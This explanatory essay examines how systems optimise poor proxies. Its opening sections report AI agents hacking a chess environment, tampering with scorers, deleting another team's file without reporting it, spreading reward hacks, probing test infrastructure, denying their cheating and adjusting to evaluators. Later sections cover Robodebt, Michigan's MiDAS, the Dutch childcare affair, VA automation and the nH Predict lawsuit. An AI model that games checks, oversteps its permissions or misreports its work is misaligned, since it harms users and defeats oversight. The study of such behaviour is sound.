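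In an early and much-quoted experiment, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat (summarised in Ward, 2026, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*). OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game. In 88% of its runs it hacked the game environment, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces.

More recent tests use ordinary office and programming tasks. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It gives a cheating rate for each of 20 models, meaning the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

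| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, which freed the space and made the task look complete. It then finished without reporting the deletion.

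With so few scenarios, small differences between models mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which includes the scores of several models ranked near it, but sampling error cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in some of the companies it ranks.

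A model that rarely cheats in one test may still cheat in another, because cheating depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect of seeing a cheat accepted carried over to new problems, on which agents cheated 70% of the time if they had earlier seen one accepted and 32% of the time if they had not.

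A faked result first harms whoever asked for the work. A firm that uses a coding agent bears the loss from broken software, so it has a reason to check, but it may not find the fault until much later. Others can be harmed too, like the team whose file disappeared. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them as harmless or easy to recover from, 17% as costly to put right and 3% as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about routine use. Only 6% concern reward hacking as such, while many more describe an overeager agent that did things nobody had asked for.

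Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the same fault could become far more dangerous. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he worried that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the people and programs that grade them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Cheating rates support the starting point of that forecast, that models trained to score well often learn ways of scoring well that nobody wanted, but they cannot confirm the forecast itself.

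### Does greater capability help?

There is a good reason to expect more capable models to do better. The sales firm's model could not have followed an instruction to ignore customers taken from colleagues, because it worked only with numbers in a ledger. A language model can read such an instruction and apply it to cases the writer did not foresee. Users can therefore describe more of what they want in words instead of turning it into a number.

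*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how much written rules reduce cheating by AI models. The study gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, first without any rule against cheating, then with a short rule, and then with a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant failure. Without a rule, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The written rules reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest rules, and four models cheated more after receiving a rule. Models also switched methods, from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

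Instructions like these guide a finished model, but its training depends on scores. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time of the April update, but the reward signals used in training still produced a sycophantic model.

Newer models cheat less in some comparisons and more in others. Claude Opus 5.5 has a much lower cheating rate than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests, and the Gemini 4 models do far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But in the chess experiment, the older o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of its runs, against 88% for the stronger o3. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that this model went out of bounds more often than two of its predecessors. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's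 table. Gray Swan and the institute measure different things, so their results do not prove that OpenAI fixed the problem between versions, but they make it hard to believe that cheating simply rises or falls with ability.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined a range of models and found that every one attempted to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not attempt it consistently more or less often, and AISI thinks the details of training matter more than capability. This is fairly encouraging, since developers can change how they train a model. However, each cheat may become more concerning as models improve, because a capable model can find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. When asked about their own cheating, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

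In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expected that fixing reward hacks and improving graders would work for the next few generations of models, but he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping control of a superintelligent one. Part of the difficulty is that developers judge their progress by tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it did better on a set of tests someone built. If a developer trains a model against a test for cheating, the model may cheat less in general or only on that test.

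Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models cannot learn the answers from training data, but a model may still recognise that it is taking a test. Christiano said in Toronto that this already happens, and that systems adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

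## What happened when benefit and insurance decisions were automated?

Governments and insurers have mostly used software much simpler than a chatbot to decide claims. Australia's Robodebt scheme, the best-documented failure, depended on a sum that anyone could have checked on a pocket calculator. It and similar systems still did great harm, because the people affected had little money to live on while they disputed the decisions, and many of the errors looked like savings to the organisation that made them.

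### Robodebt's stand-in for fortnightly income

Australia reduces income support as recipients earn more, and the law bases the calculation on their earnings in each fortnight. Recipients therefore reported their earnings every fortnight to the Department of Human Services (DHS). The tax office had a separate record of what employers paid each worker over the year. If the annual figure was higher than the fortnightly reports suggested, the person might have under-reported and been overpaid, or might have earned the extra money while not on benefit.

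DHS wanted to recover overpayments and identified 866,857 possible cases over three financial years, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, which reproduces passages from a public inquiry's report on the scheme. Compliance officers had already reviewed about 20,000 files for each of those years. They read each file, contacted the recipient and could use legal powers to get information from employers.

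Robodebt replaced most of this work with software. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. The software took a person's income for the year from the tax records, divided it equally among the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, DHS asked the person to explain the difference, and demanded repayment if they didn't. DHS aimed to find people it had overpaid, and used the average as a proxy for a person's actual earnings in each fortnight.

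The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and ran under several names until November 2019.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a recipient earns above A$100. (The real rules are more complex.) Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. She receives A$6,500 in total and is entitled to all of it.

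Mia's income for the year is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The table shows what this average does to each of the 13 fortnights she spent on benefit:

| | Using her real income | Using her average income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Income above A$100 | A$0 | A$900 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit received | A$500 | A$500 |
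| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment adds up to A$5,850. Mia seems to owe 90% of the benefit she received, although she did nothing wrong.

Suppose Tom earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claims the same benefit for the last 13 fortnights and reports no income. He really does owe A$5,850. The tax office's annual figure is A$26,000 for both Tom and Mia, so DHS could not tell them apart without knowing when each of them earned the money.

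Averaging did less harm if an employer had given accurate dates. DHS often spread the income over the employment period the employer had stated, which might be shorter than a year. If Mia's employer had reported that her job ended after 13 fortnights, the software would have put all her earnings in the correct half of the year. But the stated period didn't always match the time a person had worked, and an even split would still be wrong for someone with irregular shifts.

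Many people on income support have irregular earnings, so DHS used its proxy, averaged income, most on the people for whom it worked worst. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. This is unlikely to be true of people without standard full-time hours, and especially of students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

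The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) explains that officials had occasionally used income averaging before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. DHS knew how badly averaging worked without such evidence. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts that staff calculated by averaging differed from those they calculated by hand. That figure includes debts that were only slightly wrong, so it does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing. The inquiry concluded from the later pilot that about 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

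### Proving the department wrong

Before Robodebt, officials who noticed a discrepancy had to find out whether a debt existed. Under the scheme, DHS gave recipients an income figure and a period of employment, and recipients had to show that these did not prove a debt. If they did not reply, or their reply did not explain the discrepancy, the software averaged the income over that period and DHS pursued any debt it calculated.

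Mia would have needed payslips or bank statements showing when she earned her A$26,000. The scheme went back about five years, and DHS had given recipients no reason to keep such records at the time. Her employer might have closed. She might also have moved house and never seen the letter. The software would then have treated her silence as an admission, which made failure to reply a second proxy, in this case for owing money.

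DHS could also add a 10% penalty, which would raise Mia's debt to A$6,435, almost as much as she had received in benefit. The law allowed this penalty only if a person had failed to report a change in income, and an average cannot show that. The inquiry found that officials seem to have assumed that anyone with a debt had failed to report a change.

People then had to repay the money or keep disputing the debt while DHS collected it. If current recipients did not agree to a repayment plan within 28 days, DHS deducted instalments from their benefits. It sent debt collectors after former recipients and had their tax refunds or savings seized, mostly through computer-generated notices. The government could also stop people with debts from leaving the country. Someone facing these threats might reasonably pay a debt she did not owe, and DHS would have counted her payment as a saving.

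DHS still had staff who could have caught mistakes, but in January 2017 a DHS employee told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. The minister's office dismissed her claims as incorrect. The inquiry noted that DHS introduced a manual check around this time, and took this as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

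### Why the scheme lasted more than four years

The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned about averaging before the scheme began. One of its lawyers advised in 2014 that a debt calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 DSS told DHS that the plan would need new legislation. DHS responded by removing words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" from its brief to the minister, but kept averaging in the plan. That March, a Cabinet committee approved a proposal stating that the way officials assessed income would not change.

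Ministers wanted savings, and the officials running the scheme judged it by how many reviews they completed and how much money they saved. The scheme relied on a poor proxy for people's income, and the false debts that resulted could improve both figures. Throughout 2016, officials reported great success to the minister and left out their staff's concerns.

Several outside bodies examined the scheme without stopping it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases, but DHS kept using it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful. The inquiry found that both departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office, and that DSS had done so by falsely claiming that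 DHS had changed the plan to meet its concerns. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process broke the law, and in November the government stopped raising debts from averages alone.

After a change of government, a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme. It reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In 2026, the anti-corruption commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 as they prepared the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who was the minister in early 2015 and later became prime minister. It did not refer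 Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because some of their key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

### Who paid for Robodebt

According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, the government expected the wider package of measures that included the scheme to save A$1.5 billion over five years. Much of the saving depended on removing staff from the process, but the online system worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to answer enquiries.

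The errors harmed recipients first. When the government abandoned the scheme, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Some people had gone without food, and the Royal Commission knew of a number who had died by suicide after DHS raised debts against them. It did not decide how far the scheme had caused each death, but found that none of the deaths had led either department to review the scheme as a whole.

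The first Robodebt class action settlement provided A$112 million in compensation. Money magazine reports that 54% of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter less than A$50. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the parties had not considered in that settlement. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a second settlement, worth A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of about A$3,800 each.

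Even this payout could have reduced people's benefits if the government had treated it as income. Under the invented rules above, receiving A$3,800 in one fortnight would reduce that fortnight's benefit to zero. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned to exempt the payments from tax and income tests through legislation, and to pay people before the end of 2026.

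SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and the two settlements add up to about that much, so the figure probably includes the write-offs, even though the government loses nothing it was entitled to by cancelling a debt that Mia never owed. A total calculated this way would also leave out A$971 million that Money magazine counts in costs to government agencies. Whatever the right total is, taxpayers bore most of it, and it is unclear whether DHS recovered enough in genuine overpayments to cover even the cost of collecting them.

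The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends restoring a six-year limit on recovering old debts. It also recommends that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules in the software. These measures would have helped Mia contest her debt, though she would still have had to do the work herself.

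### A separate ruling on when income counts

In 2026, Australia's High Court ruled on a different problem, *income apportionment*, in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services*. Apportionment divides the pay on a payslip between benefit fortnights when the pay period does not match them. It usually deals with a much shorter period than Robodebt, which spread up to a year's income over many fortnights.

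Dino (2026) summarises the dispute in *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case*. Chaplin had worked casually at a grocery store while receiving youth allowance, and had mistakenly reported his pay after tax instead of before tax. His weekly payslips did not show which days he had worked. He argued that officials could not count income at all if they could not tell which fortnight he had earned it in. The court disagreed, ruling that if officials know a person received income but cannot establish when it was earned, they must count it in the fortnight when they can show the person received it.

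This ruling does not make Robodebt lawful, because officials in Chaplin's case had evidence of when he received the money, whereas an annual total does not show when income was received. Under the court's rule, Mia's wages would count in the first half of the year, when her employer paid her, and she would owe nothing.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

In October 2013, two years before Robodebt, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently, a harsher judgement than Robodebt's. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says the state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between records and could treat an unexplained one as fraud. But claimants and employers can both make honest mistakes on forms, so a discrepancy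 is a poor proxy for an intention to deceive.

Michigan's MiDAS system made about 50,000 fraud findings by August 2015. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that an initial state review found an error rate of 93%. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* adds that this rate applied to findings that no person had reviewed. The state had by then confirmed that more than 20,000 findings were false. If those made up 93% of the findings without human review, about 22,000 findings had no human review, fewer than half of the total. The Ford School estimates that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people in total, so the findings that people had reviewed were often wrong too.

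In Michigan, as in Australia, the accused were the first to pay for the errors. The Michigan Attorney General acknowledged in *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) that the case resulted from the wrongful seizure of people's pay, tax refunds and other assets without due process. A state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

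In 2017 the state ended one lawsuit by agreeing to further reviews. A lawyer expected these to reverse the fraud findings against more than 35,000 people and to get many of them refunds. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could also be compensated for the harm done to them, and the state settled for US$20 million. Michigan Public (2022) reported that this settlement excluded some of those wrongly accused, depending on when the state had first taken their money. Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people shared the settlement and quotes a lawyer as saying they would all get back more than they had lost. Those 3,200 people are about 8% of the 40,000.

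### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance, and the tax administration settled the final amount later. From 2013, it used a model trained on past cases to score each application's risk of being incorrect, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones. The inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The proxy was therefore resemblance to earlier applications that officials had judged incorrect. It could not distinguish parents who had misread a form from those who were cheating, and it put foreigners under more suspicion.

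The penalties came from the law as officials applied it, not from the model. Officials took an all-or-nothing approach, so a parent who could not show that she had paid her own small share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. A better model would have chosen different families to check, but those who had made an honest mistake would still have faced ruinous repayments.

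The treasury gained from each repayment, while parents bore the losses for years. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice and found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for processing nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. The fine moved money between public bodies, so it cost taxpayers little overall and gave parents nothing. The state has since offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, at taxpayers' expense.

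### Faster decisions on veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), facing a large backlog, automated part of its claims process to pay people sooner. Delay also harms veterans who qualify for disability payments. Paul Shute, a former director of VA benefits automation, told The War Horse that collecting and interpreting evidence took about 86% of the time a claim was pending. The VA's Automated Decision Support tool speeds up this work, but Shute stressed that it does not decide the final disability rating.

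In November 2026 the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism reported that, according to VA employees, an automated tool for reviewing claims makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to a denial (Hogan, 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*). Staff who use the tool daily are well placed to notice its mistakes, but their accounts do not establish how often it makes them.

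The VA's inspector general reviewed 60 high blood pressure claims for which software had searched medical records and written a summary for staff. *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023) reports that 37% of the first 30 summaries and 57% of the next 30 were deficient, and that staff then wrongly decided more than a quarter of the 60 claims. What the software found in a veteran's records served as a proxy for their full medical history. A person made every decision, but someone who relies on an incomplete summary may not realise that anything is missing.

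The inspector general has also examined a system that can decide some claims without human involvement. After a death connected with military service, it reads documents such as the death certificate and applies fixed rules to decide whether the family should get a benefit. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found at least 8,000 decisions or letters with deficiencies, such as leaving out findings in the family's favour. At least 2% of the decisions had legal errors, which led to an estimated US$2.7 million in improper payments. The VA checked automated claims less rigorously than others. Its quality staff agreed with the errors the inspectors identified.

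Some of these errors were wrongful grants. Task & Purpose quotes Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans, who hoped that improper approvals were rare and still supported automation for claims that depend on clear rules. Taxpayers pay for a wrongful grant, while a wrongful denial leaves a veteran or a bereaved family without money they are owed, possibly through a long appeal.

It is harder to say whether automation has made the VA's decisions worse overall. The War Horse reports that the department processed 84% of claims entirely correctly, its best result in two years, but also that its accuracy has been below target for more than a decade, so many of the errors have older causes. Some veterans' advocates blame the pressure for speed, and *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) links the effort to clear the backlog to wrong decisions and long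 appeals. The size of the backlog is also a proxy, because a claim leaves the backlog as soon as the department decides it, whether the decision is right or wrong.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Courts or official reviewers have established serious errors in the government cases, but the claims in the best-known private insurance case are still allegations. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, whose division Optum sold the hospital algorithm that predicted spending. The case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns Medicare Advantage, a programme in which the government pays private insurers to cover older Americans. These insurers keep more of their income if they pay for fewer days of care.

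A tool called nH Predict predicts how much care a patient should need after a hospital stay, for example in a nursing home. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) reports the allegation that UnitedHealthcare used the prediction to decide when to stop paying, against the advice of patients' doctors. If so, the proxy for a patient's need was the care that similar patients had received. It would underestimate the needs of anyone who recovered more slowly than similar patients for reasons that the data did not include.

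UnitedHealth denies this. It said it did not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and that these decisions followed the government's criteria and the terms of each patient's plan. It described the tool as a guide that helped it tell families and care providers what help a patient might need. The factual dispute is over how the tool was used, since a clinician could treat the same software's prediction as one piece of evidence among many or feel obliged to follow it.

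The complaint describes two patients whose care UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for. Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing home in July 2022, and his appeals failed. His family paid US$12,000 to US$14,000 a month for almost a year, until he died. Dale Tetzloff, 74, had a stroke, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. UnitedHealthcare refused to pay after 20 days. His wife appealed and won, but the company refused again after 40 days. No court has decided whether the denials were wrong or what part nH Predict played in them.

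In 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law blocked several of the claims, but he let others proceed (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). The surviving contract claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke promises in its own plan documents, whereas lawsuits over hiring software have mostly relied on discrimination law. The documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions, so how the company used nH Predict became relevant to whether it had kept its word (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026).

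In March 2026 the court therefore ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including records of whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The company later asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The patients' side objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. The court allowed the change on 1 September and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth filed its revised answer three days after the order. The parties were still preparing to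 argue whether the case could go ahead as a class action, and no court had ruled on whether the company used the tool as the families allege.

### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The lawsuit's most quoted claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The complaint bases this figure on appeals, alleging that patients who challenged a denial won more than 90% of the time. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

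Suppose that UnitedHealthcare issued 100,000 denials and that patients appealed against 0.2% of them, or 200. If 90% of those appeals succeeded, the company wrongly denied care in 180 cases. Nobody has checked the other 99,800. Assuming that appeals always reach the right result, the share of all denials that were wrong is

*e* = *av* + (1 − *a*)*u*,

where *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal, *v* is the share of appeals they win and *u* is the share of the unappealed denials that were wrong. With *a* at 0.002 and *v* at 0.9, *e* is about 5% if *u* is 5%, and about 50% if *u* is 50%. The two figures in the complaint are compatible with any error rate from 0.18% to 99.98%.

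Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone who was denied. They are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case and a doctor willing to support it, so appeals may make the denials look worse than they were. But many people with strong cases may be too ill to appeal, or may not know that they can. Appeal decisions can also be wrong, or be based on evidence that the insurer did not have at first. A high reversal rate is still a good reason for the insurer to investigate, especially if the true rate among appeals is anywhere near 90%.

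A reliable figure for wrong denials would still not give the tool's error rate, because it would leave out the cases in which UnitedHealthcare agreed to pay. If clinicians made the decisions, as the company says, the figure would also include some of their mistakes.

The Michigan state auditor's often-quoted 92% error rate for MiDAS came from appeals, in which officials upheld only 8% of fraud findings. Like the figure for nH Predict, it leaves out decisions that nobody appealed. The 93% error rate came from a state review of the findings themselves, so it is much better evidence of how often MiDAS was wrong. An equivalent review of nH Predict would have independent clinicians examine a random sample of denials, including those not appealed.

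## Why does the party that gains from automation often not pay for its errors?

An organisation that automates its decisions saves staff time on every case, including those it gets wrong. It bears some of the loss from its mistakes through refunds, lawsuits or bad publicity, and the people it decided about bear the rest. If the organisation bears little of the loss, it can profit from a system that does more harm than good. A model with invented figures shows when this happens.

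### A system that pays only its deployer

Suppose a benefits agency replaces some of its caseworkers with software and saves $48 per decision. The software wrongly refuses three more people in every 100 than the caseworkers did. Each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $2,000, for example in late rent, missed treatment and time spent disputing the decision. Applicants therefore lose an extra $60 per decision on average (3% of $2,000), which is $12 more than the agency saves.

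The agency's own accounts look better. Its cost share, *s*, is the fraction of the error cost that falls on it. If *s* is 0.1, the agency bears $6 of the $60 and comes out $42 ahead, while other people lose $54. Automation pays the agency as long as

48 > 60*s*,

which is true until *s* reaches 0.8. Even an agency that had to bear three-quarters of the harm would gain $3 per decision by automating.

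A low cost share doesn't make automation harmful by itself. If the software added only two wrongful denials per 100, the loss would be $40 per decision, and automation would be worthwhile overall whatever the value of *s*. It might still be unfair that the people wrongly denied bear most of the loss.

The agency in this example gains nothing from refusals, but an insurer may. Suppose each wrongful denial also lets an insurer keep $500 that it owed the patient. This only transfers money from the patient to the insurer, so the total is still a loss of $12 per decision, but the insurer's gain rises from $42 to $57. Making the insurer bear the whole $2,000 would no longer be quite enough to stop it unless it also had to return the $500.

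All of this assumes that deployers care only about their own money. Officials who care about claimants will behave as if *s* were higher.

### Cheap stand-ins and quick refusals

The share of error costs that a deployer bears also affects how carefully it chooses its target. Suppose the agency could spend another $20 per decision on a better stand-in, perhaps by paying experts to review and properly label past cases. This would cut the added wrongful denials from three per 100 to one.

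| Per decision | Cheap stand-in | Better stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from automation | $48 | $28 |
| Loss from added wrongful denials | $60 | $20 |
| Result for everyone together | −$12 | +$8 |
| Result for the agency if *s* = 0.1 | +$42 | +$26 |

Only the better stand-in makes automation worthwhile overall. But with *s* at 0.1, the agency would be spending $20 to avoid $4 of its own losses, so it keeps the cheap one. It would prefer the better stand-in if *s* rose above 0.5, well below the 0.8 needed to make it give up the cheap system altogether. A deployer that has a better target available will therefore abandon the cheap one at a lower *s*.

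A deployer with a low cost share will also refuse people too readily. Suppose a wrongful grant costs $1,000, all of it the agency's money, and a wrongful denial still costs $2,000. If *q* is the probability that an applicant is ineligible, refusing is better overall when

1,000*q* > 2,000(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above 67%. With *s* at 0.1, the agency counts only $200 of the loss from each wrongful denial. The condition becomes 1,000*q* > 200(1 − *q*), and it pays the agency to refuse anyone whose chance of being ineligible is above 17%.

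If the agency refuses 100 applicants who each have a 20% chance of being ineligible, it avoids about 20 wrongful grants, which saves it $20,000. It also wrongly refuses about 80 people. Their losses come to $160,000, of which the agency bears $16,000, so it ends up $4,000 better off. This can happen without anyone at the agency intending it, if someone sets the cut-off at the point that minimises the agency's costs.

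### How many people appeal?

Appeals are the most obvious way to make an organisation revisit its mistakes. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the programme at issue in the nH Predict lawsuit, often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), they fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, leaving more than 3.6 million unchallenged. The insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed, or about 380,000.

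This appeal rate is far higher than the 0.2% alleged in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, although that figure is a share of policyholders. The rate ranges from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. A reversal does not always mean that the insurer was at fault, because the original request may have lacked the right documents, as KFF notes.

Appeals are much rarer on HealthCare.gov, the US government's marketplace for individual health insurance. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million denied claims from providers in insurers' networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about three in 1,000, and insurers upheld 66% of the decisions appealed. Patients who lose an appeal to the insurer may have a right to an independent review, but they sought one in only about 4% of these cases.

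Many of those 85 million denials were probably not worth contesting. They came after treatment, and a quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. Only 5% concerned medical necessity. But some people don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent expert, and 51% weren't sure.

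Both sets of figures mix decisions by people with decisions by software. They are evidence of how rarely patients challenge an insurer, but not of how often automated decisions are wrong. They also don't give the value of *s*. If only a fifth of the Medicare Advantage refusals were wrong and every reversal was right, appeals would have corrected nearly half of the mistakes.

Even a successful appeal may barely raise the insurer's share of the error's cost. The insurer usually pays for the treatment it should have covered and for handling the appeal, but not for the patient's weeks of waiting or poorer recovery. The appeal mainly limits the patient's loss. Even if the insurer lost every appeal, it would still keep the $500 each time a patient gave up.

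### Losses that stay with the decision subject

Many losses are too small to be worth pursuing. Someone who has wrongly lost $300 may reasonably decide not to spend two days on the phone to get it back. If 10,000 people make the same choice, the deployer avoids $3 million in repayments.

Other losses go unnoticed. Neither Daniel nor the sales firm that rejected him knows that he would have been one of its best recruits. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, add that an employer may have little reason to find out. If it has more good applicants than jobs, it loses almost nothing by wrongly rejecting some of them at the first stage, but it has to interview every unsuitable applicant who gets through.

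In an ordinary market, a firm that treats people badly loses customers. But the applicants a firm rejects were never its customers, a benefit claimant has no rival agency to go to, and a patient halfway through a nursing home stay can't easily change insurer. Cofone and Strandburg expect markets and politics to protect influential groups better than others. They point out that many government systems, such as those for awarding benefits or detaining defendants before trial, mostly affect people with little influence.

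Secrecy makes all of these problems worse. A person who doesn't know that software scored her, or what it was built to predict, can't explain what it got wrong. Deployers often say that publishing the details would help people game the system or let competitors copy it. Both can be true, but Cofone and Strandburg argue that a deployer with something to hide would give the same reasons, and might even choose software nobody can interpret when a simpler system would work nearly as well.

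The vendor may be even less exposed to the loss. If its contract pays a fixed fee for each licence or each decision, it earns the same whether the decisions are right or wrong. It will lose the contract only if the deployer is unhappy, and a deployer has little reason to complain about mistakes that do it no harm. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of PredPol, which predicts crimes for police departments. They say that the police will complain if it misses a crime but not if it raises a false alarm, and that the people it wrongly flags have no say in the purchase.

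### Epic's sepsis tool

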